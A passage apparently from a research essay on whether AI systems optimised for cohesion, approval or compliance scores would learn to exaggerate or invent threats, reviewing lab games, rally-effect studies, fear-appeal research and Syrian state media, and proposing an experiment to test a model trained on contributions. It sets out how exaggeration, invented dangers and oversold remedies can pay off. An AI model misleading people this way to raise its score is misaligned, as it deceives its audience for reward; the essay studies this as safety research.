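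What a system scored on cohesion learns depends largely on whose cohesion is measured. Suppose a website with mostly Republican readers asks them how American they feel. Given Jahani and colleagues' evidence, an article about foreign enemies might well raise that score while making the same readers less willing to learn from Democrats. A score based on cooperation between the parties would fall, so training on it would steer the system away from such articles.

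### Paying to change the number

None of these experiments shows that anyone would exaggerate a threat to profit from the response. Barclay and Benard built a game in 2013 to test this. Three players play 20 rounds. At the start of each round, the high-ranking player receives 80 lab dollars (L$80) and the other two receive L$50 each. Any player can contribute to a common fund, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and split equally, so each L$1 contributed returns L$0.50 to every player, including the contributor.

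A computer also draws a risk between 0% and 100% that the group will fail. If it fails, everyone loses their earnings from that round and the one before. Each L$1 in the fund lowers the risk by half a percentage point. This gives players a selfish reason to contribute when the danger is real. Someone with L$120 at stake over two rounds gets L$0.50 back from the fund for each L$1 given and protects a further L$0.60 (0.5% of 120), for a total of L$1.10. Once the risk reaches zero, each L$1 given returns only L$0.50, so contributing loses money.

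The players never see the true risk, only an announced figure. Before the announcement, each player can secretly spend up to L$10 to move that figure by five points per L$1. This spending does not change the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 50% and one player spends L$2 to raise the announced figure. The group then sees 60%. If the players respond by contributing a total of L$80, the true risk falls by 40 points to 10%.

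The high rank is worth an extra L$30 a round. If the group survives and the two low-ranking players together have kept more money than the high-ranking one, one of the two takes over the high rank. Any money that a low-ranking player puts into the fund therefore can't be used to take that rank.

In Study 1, 66 people played this game at Cornell University. On balance, high-ranking players paid to make the danger look larger in all 20 rounds and low-ranking players did so in 18 of 20, though both could have paid to make it look smaller. High-ranking players spent an average of 2.5% of their money on this, and low-ranking players 0.9%. The exaggeration worked, with players contributing another 0.31% of their endowment for each extra point of perceived risk.

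High-ranking players spent about L$2 a round on exaggeration, which raised the announced risk by 10 points. Each of the two low-ranking players responded by giving an extra 10 × 0.31% = 3.1% of L$50, or L$1.55, for a total of L$3.10. The fund turned this into L$4.65 and returned a third, L$1.55, to each player, so the exaggerator lost L$0.45 in cash. But the exaggerator gained L$1.10 on the rivals in the contest for rank, because they had L$3.10 less to hold back and the exaggerator had only L$2 less. The extra contributions also cut the true risk of failure by about one and a half points whenever there was that much risk left to cut.

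The players responded to the announced figure even though the instructions had told everyone that any player could change it. No one ever learned the true figure, so no one could catch an exaggerator. This corresponds to p = 0 in the newsletter model.

### Competition, and the case for a benevolent lie

High-ranking players might exaggerate because they fear losing their position, or because holding it changes how people behave. To separate these explanations, Barclay and Benard had 96 new people play both the original game and a version in which the computer reassigned the high rank at random, about as often as players in Study 1 had won it from each other.

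| | Rank assigned at random | Players compete for rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on raising the announced risk, high rank | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Spent on raising the announced risk, low rank | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Contributed to the fund | 50% | 38% |
| Rounds in which the group failed | 15% | 24% |

Competition made high-ranking players exaggerate more and low-ranking players exaggerate less. Rank still made some difference when players did not have to defend it. Groups also failed about one and a half times as often under competition.

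Barclay and Benard reject the idea that the exaggeration was a "benevolent lie", meant to make everyone safer by getting people who gave too little to give more. Groups with more exaggeration didn't earn significantly more, even counting the cost of failures. The low-ranking players got back in cash exactly what they had put in, L$1.55 each. A leader who wanted to help could also have put the L$2 into the fund, which would have encouraged others to give.

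That last point is less decisive than it looks, because while there is risk left to remove, an exaggeration helps the group roughly as much as a gift does, before counting any generosity the gift inspires. The players' endowments alone come to L$360 over two rounds, so each percentage point of risk removed saves the group at least L$3.60. A gift of L$2 creates L$1 of new money and removes one point of risk, for a total benefit of about L$4.60. An exaggeration costing L$2 loses the group L$0.45 in cash but removes 1.55 points, for a total benefit of about L$5.10.

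The players' behavior is better evidence about their motives. In Study 2, people who contributed more than the median spent less on exaggeration, and Study 1 showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. If exaggerators had mainly wanted to protect the group, they should have been among its more generous members. High-ranking players also exaggerated more when their rank was at risk, even after Barclay and Benard controlled for how little the others had been contributing.

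Study 3 gave a more mixed result. Its 108 players, at Indiana University, again played two versions of the game. In the original version, high-ranking players did not spend significantly more of their money on exaggeration than low-ranking players did. In the other version, where the high-ranking player could also divide the common fund at will, they did. High-ranking players in that version took an average of 57% of the fund after contributing 37% of it. Each L$1 spent on exaggeration drew L$1 in contributions from the two low-ranking players, down from about L$1.55 in Study 1.

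### A rival or a shortage

The risk in those games had no stated source. In a 2020 experiment by the same two researchers, 120 participants played co-owners of a firm. Half were told that the risk came from rival businesses, and the other half that it came from a shortage of money. The two sets of instructions differed in less than 6% of their words, and the risks, payments and rules were identical.

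People who faced a rival contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money. The gap was widest when the announced risk was low and seemed to shrink as the risk rose, although that pattern was only marginally significant. Perhaps when failure is nearly certain, people have enough reason to act whatever the cause of the danger. If so, blaming a rival increases contributions most when the danger is small, which is also when an accurate report would raise a cohesion score least.

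Even so, players didn't spend significantly more on raising the announced risk when it came from a rival. Rank mattered less than it had in 2013. When the threat was a rival, high-ranking players spent 0.64 percentage points more of their money on exaggeration than low-ranking players did. When it was a shortage, they spent slightly less than low-ranking players, but that gap could be chance. The difference between the two results was only marginally significant. Exaggeration still drew more in contributions (L$1.80) than it cost (L$1.50).

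Across the four experiments, people of both ranks tended to inflate the announced risk, and others gave more when they saw a higher figure. There is less support for the idea that higher-ranked people exaggerate more. They clearly did in Studies 1 and 2, but in the later studies they did so only when the researchers added control over the fund or a rival.

### From three players to nations and software

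The players, most of them from university communities, couldn't talk to each other. In Study 1, ten lab dollars were worth one US dollar, so a typical exaggeration by a high-ranking player cost about 20 cents. Barclay and Benard warn that the percentages don't apply to salaries or time outside the laboratory. They also designed the game around positions that people win by outspending rivals, and say that hierarchies in which helping the group doesn't weaken a candidate, such as democracies, would need to be tested. The game doesn't show whether elected leaders gain support in real crises. Players also had no way to check an alarm, although Barclay and Benard expect repeated false alarms to make an audience skeptical.

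They predict more exaggeration where it is easier or reaches more people. How much the exaggerator gains from a larger audience depends on who collects the proceeds. In Study 1, L$2 of exaggeration drew L$1.55 from each listener. Suppose 100 people heard the same announcement and each contributed that much, for a total of L$155. If the fund still grew by half and 101 members shared it equally, the exaggerator would get back only L$2.30, barely more than the L$2 spent. A leader or company that took 10% of every contribution would get L$15.50, or L$155,000 with a million listeners. So an ordinary member of a large group has little reason to pay to exaggerate a threat, but someone who takes a cut of every contribution has a strong incentive to do so. Platforms that earn money from each user's activity have that same incentive, and generating another alarming sentence with a language model costs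 almost nothing.

In the listeners' half of the experiment, people gave more when they saw a higher announced danger, and that result carries over to software. The exaggerators' choices are not evidence of what a trained model would write, because the exaggerators were people who understood the rules and wanted to win.

It is still unclear whether effects this small would show up in a training signal. Suppose an alarming newsletter raised Friday ratings by 0.08 standard deviations, a figure borrowed from the war studies and probably generous for a newsletter. To detect that difference reliably, a researcher would need about 2,500 readers for each version. A training program that keeps whichever version scored higher can select the alarming one without reliable detection. With 200 readers per version, the alarming one would win in about 79% of weeks. If the true effect were only 0.02, it would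 win in about 56 to 58% of weeks, and luck would largely decide what the company's assistant learned. On a platform with half a million users per version, the alarming one would win practically every time, even with the smaller effect.

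## Whether conflicts and attacks raise support for leaders

Approval polls give a national leader something like the newsletter's Friday rating. In the United States, approval has sometimes jumped when the country came under threat. On September 10, 2001, 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington the next day, and by September 15 his approval was 85%. A week later it reached 90%, the highest of any American president, according to Nägel, Nivette and Czymara's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. His father's approval rose from 64% to 82% within about a week in January 1991, when American forces attacked the Iraqi army, and to 89% after the ceasefire, according to RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026).

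Political scientists call this kind of short-term rise in support a rally effect. In 1970, John Mueller wrote that the events that produce one are international, directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and are specific, dramatic and sharply focused. *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017), a review of the research, notes that Mueller saw rallies as brief interruptions in the general decline of a president's popularity. A long war made the decline steeper. Later researchers extended the term to terrorist attacks, pandemics and other countries.

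### Patriotism or silence

The patriotic explanation is the common-enemy effect on a national scale. People who feel threatened as Americans identify more strongly with the nation, and the president represents the nation.

The rival explanation, opinion leadership, is that a foreign danger helps a president only because it quiets his critics, not because it causes a surge of feeling. When a crisis breaks, the president has most of the information, and opposition politicians either keep quiet or offer vague support. Reporters mostly relay the debate among officials, so they have little criticism to report. The public hears unusually favorable news about the president and thinks better of him.

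Murray describes two cases that the political scientist Richard Brody used against the patriotic explanation. North Korea once captured an American ship and its crew, and Cambodia later did the same. Approval of the president fell after the first capture and surged after the second, which is odd if rallying is a reflex. But silence among critics doesn't easily explain why Americans also came to think better of Congress, the government in general and even the economy during the Gulf War in 1991. The same thing happened on a larger scale after September 11. Murray concludes that both explanations help explain why people rally.

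If patriotism causes rallies, a message about a danger could raise a leader's approval by itself. But if rallies happen because rival politicians stop criticizing the leader, the message achieves little unless those politicians also go quiet, which a chatbot can't control. A feed has more control, because it could imitate a rally without mentioning any danger by showing people less criticism of the government.

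### Counting the forgotten crises

Early studies typically found that a crisis raised a president's approval by 5 to 7 points. But the researchers had mostly picked well-known crises, which may be well known partly because the public reacted strongly to them. Later researchers used complete lists and found a smaller effect. Murray reports one study of major American military deployments short of combat from 1950 to 1984, in which the average change in approval was zero. Another study, of 41 international crises, found an average rise of 1.4 points.

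Baker and Oneal's *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (2001) examined all 193 militarized disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The average rally, or rise in support for the president, after a use of force was too small to distinguish from chance. Disputes that arose during a crisis, but not during an ongoing war, raised support by about 3.5 points. Only full-scale wars, which made up about four of the cases (2%), reliably brought large rallies.

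Baker and Oneal also found that rallies were more likely when the White House issued statements about the dispute and both parties backed its policy, and that they were larger when the *New York Times* gave the story a prominent headline. They took this as support for opinion leadership, but that support is weaker than it looks because presidents and editors probably give most attention to crises that would have stirred the public anyway.

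A stronger design uses surveys that happen to be under way when something unexpected occurs, and compares people who answered just before the event with those who answered just after it. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) applies this design to 46 militarized disputes in 27 countries, with 34,118 responses. On average, the disputes lowered approval of national leaders, though some circumstances made the drop smaller. Many such disputes are minor, and respondents who never heard of one can't have reacted to it, but that would pull the average effect toward zero rather than turn a rise in approval into a fall.

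### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism is closer to what an alarming message describes, because it threatens ordinary people and the government usually didn't choose it. In *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, Godefroidt pooled 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Some compared people before and after an attack, while others had people read about terrorism or asked how much they feared it. Godefroidt converted every result into a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

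The average correlation between terrorism and rallying was 0.090. For hostility toward out-groups it was 0.126, which Godefroidt translates into a drop of about 7 points on a scale of feelings toward illegal immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the same conversion, the average rally is a rise of about 5 points on a similar scale.

Much of that average comes from one event. The rally correlation was 0.224, or 12 to 13 points, in studies of September 11, compared with 0.061, or about 3 points, in all the others. Studies in Israel, which has had far more terrorism than most of the countries in the sample, averaged 0.004. Godefroidt suggests that the literature may largely have measured a rally around President Bush. The rally studies also showed signs of publication bias. Studies that found no rally may have gone unpublished, so even 0.061 could be too high.

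The hostility figure needs similar caution. The average correlation was 0.167 in studies that only compared people's answers, but people who already dislike immigrants may well report more fear of terrorism. The average was 0.090 in experiments. In studies that used exposure to a specific act of violence, it was only 0.044, which could be due to chance. Hostility was strongest toward groups that people associated with the attackers, but it also rose toward groups with no such link.

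Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, avoided the problem of unpublished studies by analyzing every case themselves. They looked for all jihadist attacks that killed at least one civilian while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in the same country. They found eight, in the Netherlands, France, Germany, Russia and Israel, and compared trust in the police, courts, parliament and politicians before and after each attack.

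None of the average effects was statistically significant. Trust in parliament came closest, with a rise of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 10. The effects varied widely between attacks. Trust rose in France after the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015, but hardly changed in Germany after a truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016. In Russia, people trusted the police and the courts less after the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011. Voters can respond to an attack by asking why the government failed to prevent it.

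### A rally in one region

The best evidence for a rally outside the United States comes from Spain, where the Basque separatist group ETA killed 820 people between 1968 and 2009. Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico (2025), in *Voters rally around the incumbent in the aftermath of terrorist attacks*, searched about 2,000 attacks and 2,000 surveys for overlapping dates. They kept only attacks that made the front page of the newspaper *El País*, which left 142 attack-survey pairs involving 93 attacks.

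After an attack, the share of people in that region who intended to vote for the governing party rose by about 4 points, a large rise given that the average there was around 13%. Support for the opposition fell by about 3 points. Neither changed in the rest of the country. The rise lasted at least a week. Attacks on civilians had the largest effect, and attacks on soldiers and police had none.

Nearly all of the gain went to conservative governments, and the effect under the Socialists was close to zero. A threat may mainly help leaders whom voters already regard as tough on that kind of threat. If so, the same alarming message would raise support for one party but not another.

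These results conflict less with the European study than they seem to. Nägel and colleagues compared whole countries and asked about trust, whereas the Spanish effect concerned voting and appeared only in the attacked region. If a tenth of a country's respondents live in the attacked region, a 4-point rise there adds only 0.4 points to the national figure. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the *Charlie Hebdo* murders changed opinion across France.

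Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 1,200 people, years after ETA had stopped killing. Half of them read a short, accurate text about ETA's history. Of those who read it, 43% strongly agreed that in difficult times everyone should support the government of the day, whatever its politics, compared with 28% of the rest. Reading about a past danger therefore raised strong agreement by 15 percentage points, but agreeing with that principle takes much less commitment than voting for a government one dislikes.

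*Double-Edged Bullets*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, matched all deadly domestic attacks in Spain from 1977 to 2008 with local results in national elections. Attacks in the last quarter of a government's term helped it at the polls, while earlier attacks hurt it. The researchers explain this by arguing that voters both rally behind the government after an attack and blame it, and that the blame lasts longer.

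### Ukraine, Canada and Iran

People can also rally around an institution. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 began while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in 15 countries. *Entangled fates* (Muhammad and Undzėnas, 2025) compares answers from the two weeks before the invasion with those from the two weeks after. Support for further European unification rose by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, then returned to its earlier level about three weeks after the invasion.

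The rise was as large among people who felt little attachment to Europe as among those who felt a lot. It was larger among people interested in politics, and larger in countries outside the EU (0.79) than inside it (0.27). This looks more like a judgment that unity would be useful than a surge of shared identity. If so, exaggerating the danger could raise the score, but so might evidence that the institution works. Respondents were indeed more supportive after Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv in early April than before.

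A rally against an external threat may have decided Canada's 2025 election. Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it the 51st state, and the governing Liberals, who had been far behind in the polls, won in April. Agenda Pública (2026) presents this as a case of a rally turning into electoral advantage. But the Liberals had also just replaced an unpopular prime minister, Justin Trudeau, with Mark Carney, so it is unclear how much of their recovery was due to the threat.

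Trump's approval did not rise after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader. Ramsay and Gallagher's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026) reports that his average approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on April 7. By mid-August it was five points below its prewar level. Lange's *Poll* (2026) reports that a September Reuters/Ipsos poll found his approval at a record low of 32%, with 34% approving of the strikes. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) lists the Iran campaign among the issues that led Republicans to lose both chambers of Congress.

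In a Fox News poll from the first days of the war, 61% of respondents called Iran a real threat to national security. But most respondents to a Quinnipiac poll a week later thought the threat had not been imminent, and a Quinnipiac analyst told The Washington Times (2026) that this was why Trump wasn't getting a rally in support. Perceived threat was therefore not enough to produce a rally, and people may also have to believe that the danger is immediate and that their leader didn't bring it on.

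Partisanship is another possible explanation. About four in five Democrats and three in five independents did not support the war, which fits Jahani and colleagues' finding that news of a foreign enemy can deepen the divide between the parties. Ramsay and Gallagher warn that Trump's tariffs and the violence of his immigration enforcement were also reducing his support, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the war. Still, a rally as large as the one in 1991 would have shown up in the polls despite these other influences.

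One failed rally doesn't disprove the effect, but large rallies seem to be rare. Morris (2026) counts only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War that clearly raised a president's approval.

### Do leaders act on the incentive?

According to the diversionary theory of war, leaders in trouble at home start or escalate conflicts abroad to win back support. Political scientists have looked for this pattern among American presidents and other leaders for decades, and Murray calls the results inconsistent and inconclusive. She thinks the rally research helps explain why, since presidents have little reason to manufacture a crisis if most crises barely raise their support. Baker and Oneal estimated that a president could expect to gain at most about 5 points under favorable conditions, and thought this too little to justify the risks.

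Diversion could also be more common than the statistics suggest. Foreign governments may avoid giving a pretext to a rival leader who is in difficulty, in which case the leaders with the strongest motive would have the fewest opportunities.

These studies test war as a way of raising alarm. War is expensive and kills people, and the leader may lose, whereas describing an existing rival as more dangerous than it is takes only a speech. A leader who would never start a war for 3 points might well exaggerate a threat for 3 points, as players did for small stakes in Barclay and Benard's laboratory games. The record on diversionary war is therefore weak evidence about exaggeration, which is what a language model could supply.

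Leaders can't always raise support for a war by explaining it. Ramsay and Gallagher found no point in March or April 2026 when the administration's explanations raised support for the war. In one poll, 62% of respondents said the administration hadn't explained its reasons clearly.

### Glaeser's model of hatred

The economist Edward Glaeser's *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2005) models politicians who tell stories about an out-group's crimes and voters who decide whether to believe them. The stories work through repetition, whether or not they are true.

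A politician gains from such stories when an opponent's policies would benefit the out-group. If a minority is poorer than average, for example, redistribution would help it. A politician who opposes redistribution then gains by making voters hate the minority, because voters who want to harm the group will oppose policies that help it. If the minority is rich, the politician who favors redistribution has the incentive instead. Which group becomes the target depends on whom the policies affect, and the group's actual conduct may be irrelevant.

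Voters could check the stories, but they have little reason to. Suppose checking takes an afternoon, which a voter values at $20, and being deceived would lead to a policy that costs the voter $10,000. If a single vote decides the election once in ten million times, the expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent. A shopkeeper who would lose $500 a year by turning the minority away has a much better reason to check. Glaeser therefore expects hatred to decline where people gain privately from knowing the truth, for instance because they trade with the minority.

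Glaeser's account gives a reason why the detection rate, p, can be low enough to reward exaggeration. The newsletter model took p as given. In Glaeser's account, it is low for stories about people the audience never deals with and higher for stories about neighbors and customers. A system that learned from approval scores could pick up this pattern by trial and error, since stories about distant groups would draw fewer corrections.

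His politicians also don't need a rally, which lifts approval across the electorate. The American experience of 2026 suggests that this is hard to do in a divided country. A hate story only has to turn some voters against an opponent, so it can work even if it disgusts half the country. A study of average approval would miss this effect.

Glaeser applies the model to hatred of Black people in the American South, antisemitism in Europe and anti-Americanism in the Arab world. The model can account for these histories, but the cases don't test it against other explanations, and the model doesn't include an estimate of how many votes a hate story wins.

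### The reward for a system tuned on approval

Suppose a government adjusts its public messages to raise its approval rating. The evidence suggests that an ordinary crisis or attack raises approval by 0 to 4 points, with a real chance of lowering it. Approval has jumped by 20 points or more after a few spectacular events, but no message can reproduce those. Reading about a danger presumably affects people less than living through it.

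The gain is also short. Suppose an alarm raises approval by 4 points and the rise fades evenly over three weeks. Afterward, approval stays 1 point lower than it would have been, because some people blame the government for the danger or notice the exaggeration. The rise adds 6 points to the sum of weekly scores (an average of 2 points for three weeks), and the lasting loss cancels that gain by the ninth week. A system scored over the first month would learn to raise the alarm. If the system were scored over a year, the alarm would lower its average approval score by about 0.8 points. A system scored only on election day would raise alarms only in the last three weeks of the campaign, much as one would expect from the Spanish results.

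It is unclear whether such a system could sustain the gain in support by raising one alarm after another. Murray reports that the public seldom rallies to a new crisis when the country is already at war. But Spanish voters were still rallying after decades of attacks.

A system that questioned people right after each message would learn faster than one that relied on a weekly national poll. It would also measure a larger effect, since the Spanish readers' answers had moved by 15 points at that point.

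Such a system also wouldn't be limited to the average effect. In the study of eight jihadist attacks, differences between the attacks accounted for 68% to 82% of the variation in the results. A system can't control some causes of such differences, such as which party governs and whether the opposition keeps quiet. But the Spanish and American evidence suggests that people respond most to dangers that are close to home, aimed at civilians and about to happen, and a language model can make almost any danger sound like that.

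## Whether fear makes people comply

People can obey a leader they dislike, and they can do so without trusting their neighbors. A system scored on compliance, such as the share of residents who evacuate or of employees who install a security update, is therefore optimizing something that neither an approval poll nor the Friday question measures. Compliance scores, like counts of clicks on a headline, are often available within minutes.

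### Frightening messages

Psychologists have spent about six decades testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations further toward the recommendation than milder messages or none. If half of an audience would have complied anyway, an effect of that size would raise compliance to about 61%.

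The effect of fear messages was 0.43 when they assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when they didn't. It was also 0.43 for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. Messages that stressed only how bad the danger was had no clear effect on behavior, but those that also stressed the audience's own risk did. A system scored on a single click would be seeking a one-time action, the kind fear influences more, and it would gain more from telling people they are at risk themselves than from adding detail about how bad the danger is.

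More fear may not make a message more effective beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than moderate ones (a difference of −0.05). That would limit what a system could gain by exaggerating threats. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so an extra gain nearly as large as the average effect remains possible.

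One of the pooled studies, from 1974, comes close to testing an invented threat. Warnings about marijuana hardly changed intentions (−0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among those who did), but a warning about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. People presumably already had opinions about marijuana but had no existing beliefs to weigh against the claims about the fictional drug. This is a single result from 194 people, but it suggests that inventing a danger can work better than describing a familiar one.

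### Overselling the remedy

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated two kinds of assurance in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, using 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behavior. Fear appeals had more influence when they included an assurance that the action works, such as a statement that the vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference. These findings don't independently confirm the earlier result, because the new search supplied only 15 of the comparisons and most of the others came from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list.

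A system scored on compliance could therefore gain by exaggerating the remedy as well as the danger. Suppose a city uses an assistant to persuade residents to install a neighborhood alert app. "Burglaries are up" would persuade fewer of them than "burglaries are up, and streets with the app don't get burgled." The claim about the app could be false even if burglaries are up, and an auditor who checked only the burglary rate would miss it.

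Fear's effect on what people do is less certain than its effect on what they say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis of eight comparisons in which the effect on behavior was 0.11 and could have been chance. Researchers still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that considers fear appeals useful in only very rare cases and another that considers them generally effective.

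A developer who can't observe what people do will probably measure their stated intentions instead, for example by counting taps on "I'll do it". Training would then reward the system for frightening people even if nobody followed through.

Most of this research also concerns smoking, driving, sex and disease. Only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Their list includes a 1965 study that compared threats to the listener, to the listener's family and to the nation. The effects on attitudes were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01, but each figure is based on only 24 to 28 people, too few to conclude much. People who quit smoking out of fear also benefit from complying, so the health experiments don't show how readily frightened people would do something that may not benefit them, such as reporting a neighbor to the police.

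### Pressure from other members

People also comply because the rest of the group makes them. Coser expected groups in a long struggle to tolerate little dissent. Benard's *Cohesion From Conflict* (2012) asks two questions that follow from this idea: whether conflict between groups motivates members to enforce the group's norms on each other, and whether it makes them support centralized leadership.

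*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* reports an experiment on how punishment within groups affects spending in an existing conflict. Rival sides, either individuals or groups, spent money to improve their chance of winning a prize. Groups spent substantially more than individuals did, and more still when members could punish each other, although in theory neither the size of the sides nor the chance to punish teammates should affect spending.

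In games where people contribute to a common fund, punishment usually makes the group better off because the fund grows. In a contest, most of the extra spending is wasted, because if both sides double what they spend, each has the same chance of winning as before and everyone is poorer. A system scored on contributions would count the groups that used punishment as a success, and its score would be the same whether members gave willingly or out of fear of their teammates.

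*Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* analyzed data from 5,008 people in 25 countries. Both perceived and actual conflict were associated with a stronger preference for dominant leaders, according to Dolan (2025), in *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen*. Preferring such a leader probably makes people more willing to accept orders, but it isn't the same as obeying them. The link with perceived conflict matters more here because a message can change what people perceive without changing the conflict itself.

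### Thirty years of Syrian newspapers

In March 2001, members of Syria's ruling Ba'th Party asked Vice President Abdel Halim Khaddam why the government wasn't doing more about corruption. He replied that the country was at war, so domestic reform wasn't the priority. Alrababa'h and Blaydes (2020), in *Authoritarian media and diversionary threats*, use this exchange to illustrate diversionary threat rhetoric, their term for talk of dangers to the nation that draws attention away from problems at home. Such rhetoric offers leaders some of the benefits they seek from a diversionary war without the risk of losing one.

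Researchers hand-coded the front-page headlines of *Tishreen*, a state-controlled Syrian daily, from 1987 to 2002. About a quarter of the headlines concerned Israel, and all of those were negative. The share of headlines about Israel averaged 28% when Syria and Israel were not holding peace talks. It was 2 to 9 percentage points lower during each of the six periods of talks.

Only two of the six drops, in 1989–91 and 1999–2000, passed a permutation test, which checks how often a drop that large appears when researchers shuffle the data at random. Alrababa'h and Blaydes think the government was preparing the public for peace. Coverage also followed events. Two of its highest peaks came at the start of the first Palestinian uprising in December 1987 and during Israel's military campaign in Lebanon in April 1996, so many of the headlines were about real violence.

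They downloaded 64,977 articles published from 2005 to early 2018 in another state paper, *Al-Thawrah*, and used a topic model, a program that finds topics by looking at which words tend to occur in the same articles. They set it to find 40 topics and got largely similar results with other numbers between 20 and 50. After mass protests against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, the share of coverage about Israel and Palestine fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the share about conspiracies rose by 5.1 points and the share about national unity by 3.1.

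When the Syrian government faced its worst domestic crisis, its newspaper wrote less about its old enemy, Israel. Alrababa'h and Blaydes read articles from the first months of the uprising and found that the papers called protesters terrorists and described Syria as the victim of plots by Israel, the United States and other states. The old conflict with Israel was a poor explanation for Syrians marching against their own president, but a foreign plot explained the marches and made the marchers part of the threat. If a system's score depended on people staying off the streets, claims of that kind might raise the score more than news about a distant army.

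A topic model counts words, so it can't be used to separate true reports from lies. Several foreign governments did back the Syrian rebels, so some of the new coverage described real interference. The study also doesn't measure whether readers obeyed. Assad lost power in December 2024 (Crone's *Constructing post-Ba'athist Syria through Cultural Heritage* describes the first anniversary), but nobody can say whether he would have fallen sooner without the rhetoric.

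### When warnings prove wrong

Exaggerating threats would become less effective if people stopped responding after enough false alarms. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because anyone can see afterward that no tornado came. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States.

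In those surveys, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real rate. Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown". But the surveys relied on what residents said they did, and some may have overstated how often they take shelter.

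However, PreventionWeb describes an experiment at the University of Washington as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent study of the effect, says in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that much research hints that too many false alarms make people more reluctant to respond.

One possible reason for the difference is that laboratory participants can get many warnings close together and keep count of how many were wrong, while residents may hear only a few a year. If so, people would stop responding to a system that raised an alarm every morning sooner than to one that did so every few months.

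Continuing to heed warnings after false alarms can also be sensible. Suppose going to the basement causes a family $10 worth of trouble. One warning in four is followed by a tornado, one in a hundred of those tornadoes hits the house, and sheltering then prevents $100,000 worth of harm. Each trip to the basement is worth 0.25 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $250 on average. The family should keep going until only one warning in a hundred is followed by a tornado, when the average benefit falls to $10.

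The same arithmetic protects a dishonest system. If it persuades people that the harm would be ten times as great, they have reason to tolerate a true-alarm rate ten times lower. Nearly everyone notices when a tornado warning is wrong, so p in the newsletter model is close to 1, but the loss that follows seems to be small. The loss may be larger for lies, because people know that forecasters are guessing about the weather and may be much less forgiving of a source that knew its warning was false.

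### Testing a system trained on compliance

None of these studies trained an AI system on compliance and then measured its claims about threats. Researchers could do this with a version of Barclay and Benard's game. Three people would contribute to the common fund as before, but a language model would see the true risk of failure and write the announcement. Its reward would be the players' total contributions.

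The incentive to exaggerate would be considerable. If people responded to the model as they did to the announcements in Study 1, announcing a 100% risk when the true risk was 40% would bring in about L$33 more per round from the three players' combined L$180.

The researchers would train four copies of one model. They would reward the first for contributions, the second for contributions minus a penalty for each point of error in the announced risk, and the third only for accuracy. The fourth would get random rewards, to measure how far announcements drift when rewards don't depend on them. If only the first copy's announcements rose above the true risk, the reward for compliance would be the likely cause, and the researchers would use the second copy to find how large a penalty prevents the rise.

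The game would also separate exaggeration from invention, because any danger the model announces when the true risk is zero is invented. Coders could count how often the model added an enemy that wasn't in the rules. To study what happens when false warnings are exposed, the researchers would reveal the true risk after every round to some groups, after every fifth round to others and never to the rest. They would score the model over several rounds, so that a later loss of trust affected its score.

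Training might take many thousands of rounds, so most of the players would have to be simulations fitted to the earlier experiments. A model can learn to exploit quirks of simulated players that real people don't share, so the final test would need human players.

A second task could test whether the habit of inventing dangers carries over to a new setting. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* measured climate action with an optional tree-planting task, in which people volunteer to do tedious work screening numbers. Researchers could give the trained models accurate information about the climate and, without training them further, have them try to recruit people for this task. The amount of work people did would measure compliance better than a promise would, and the recruiting messages would show whether the first model had started inventing dangers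 where nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

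## What engagement ranking does with hostile content

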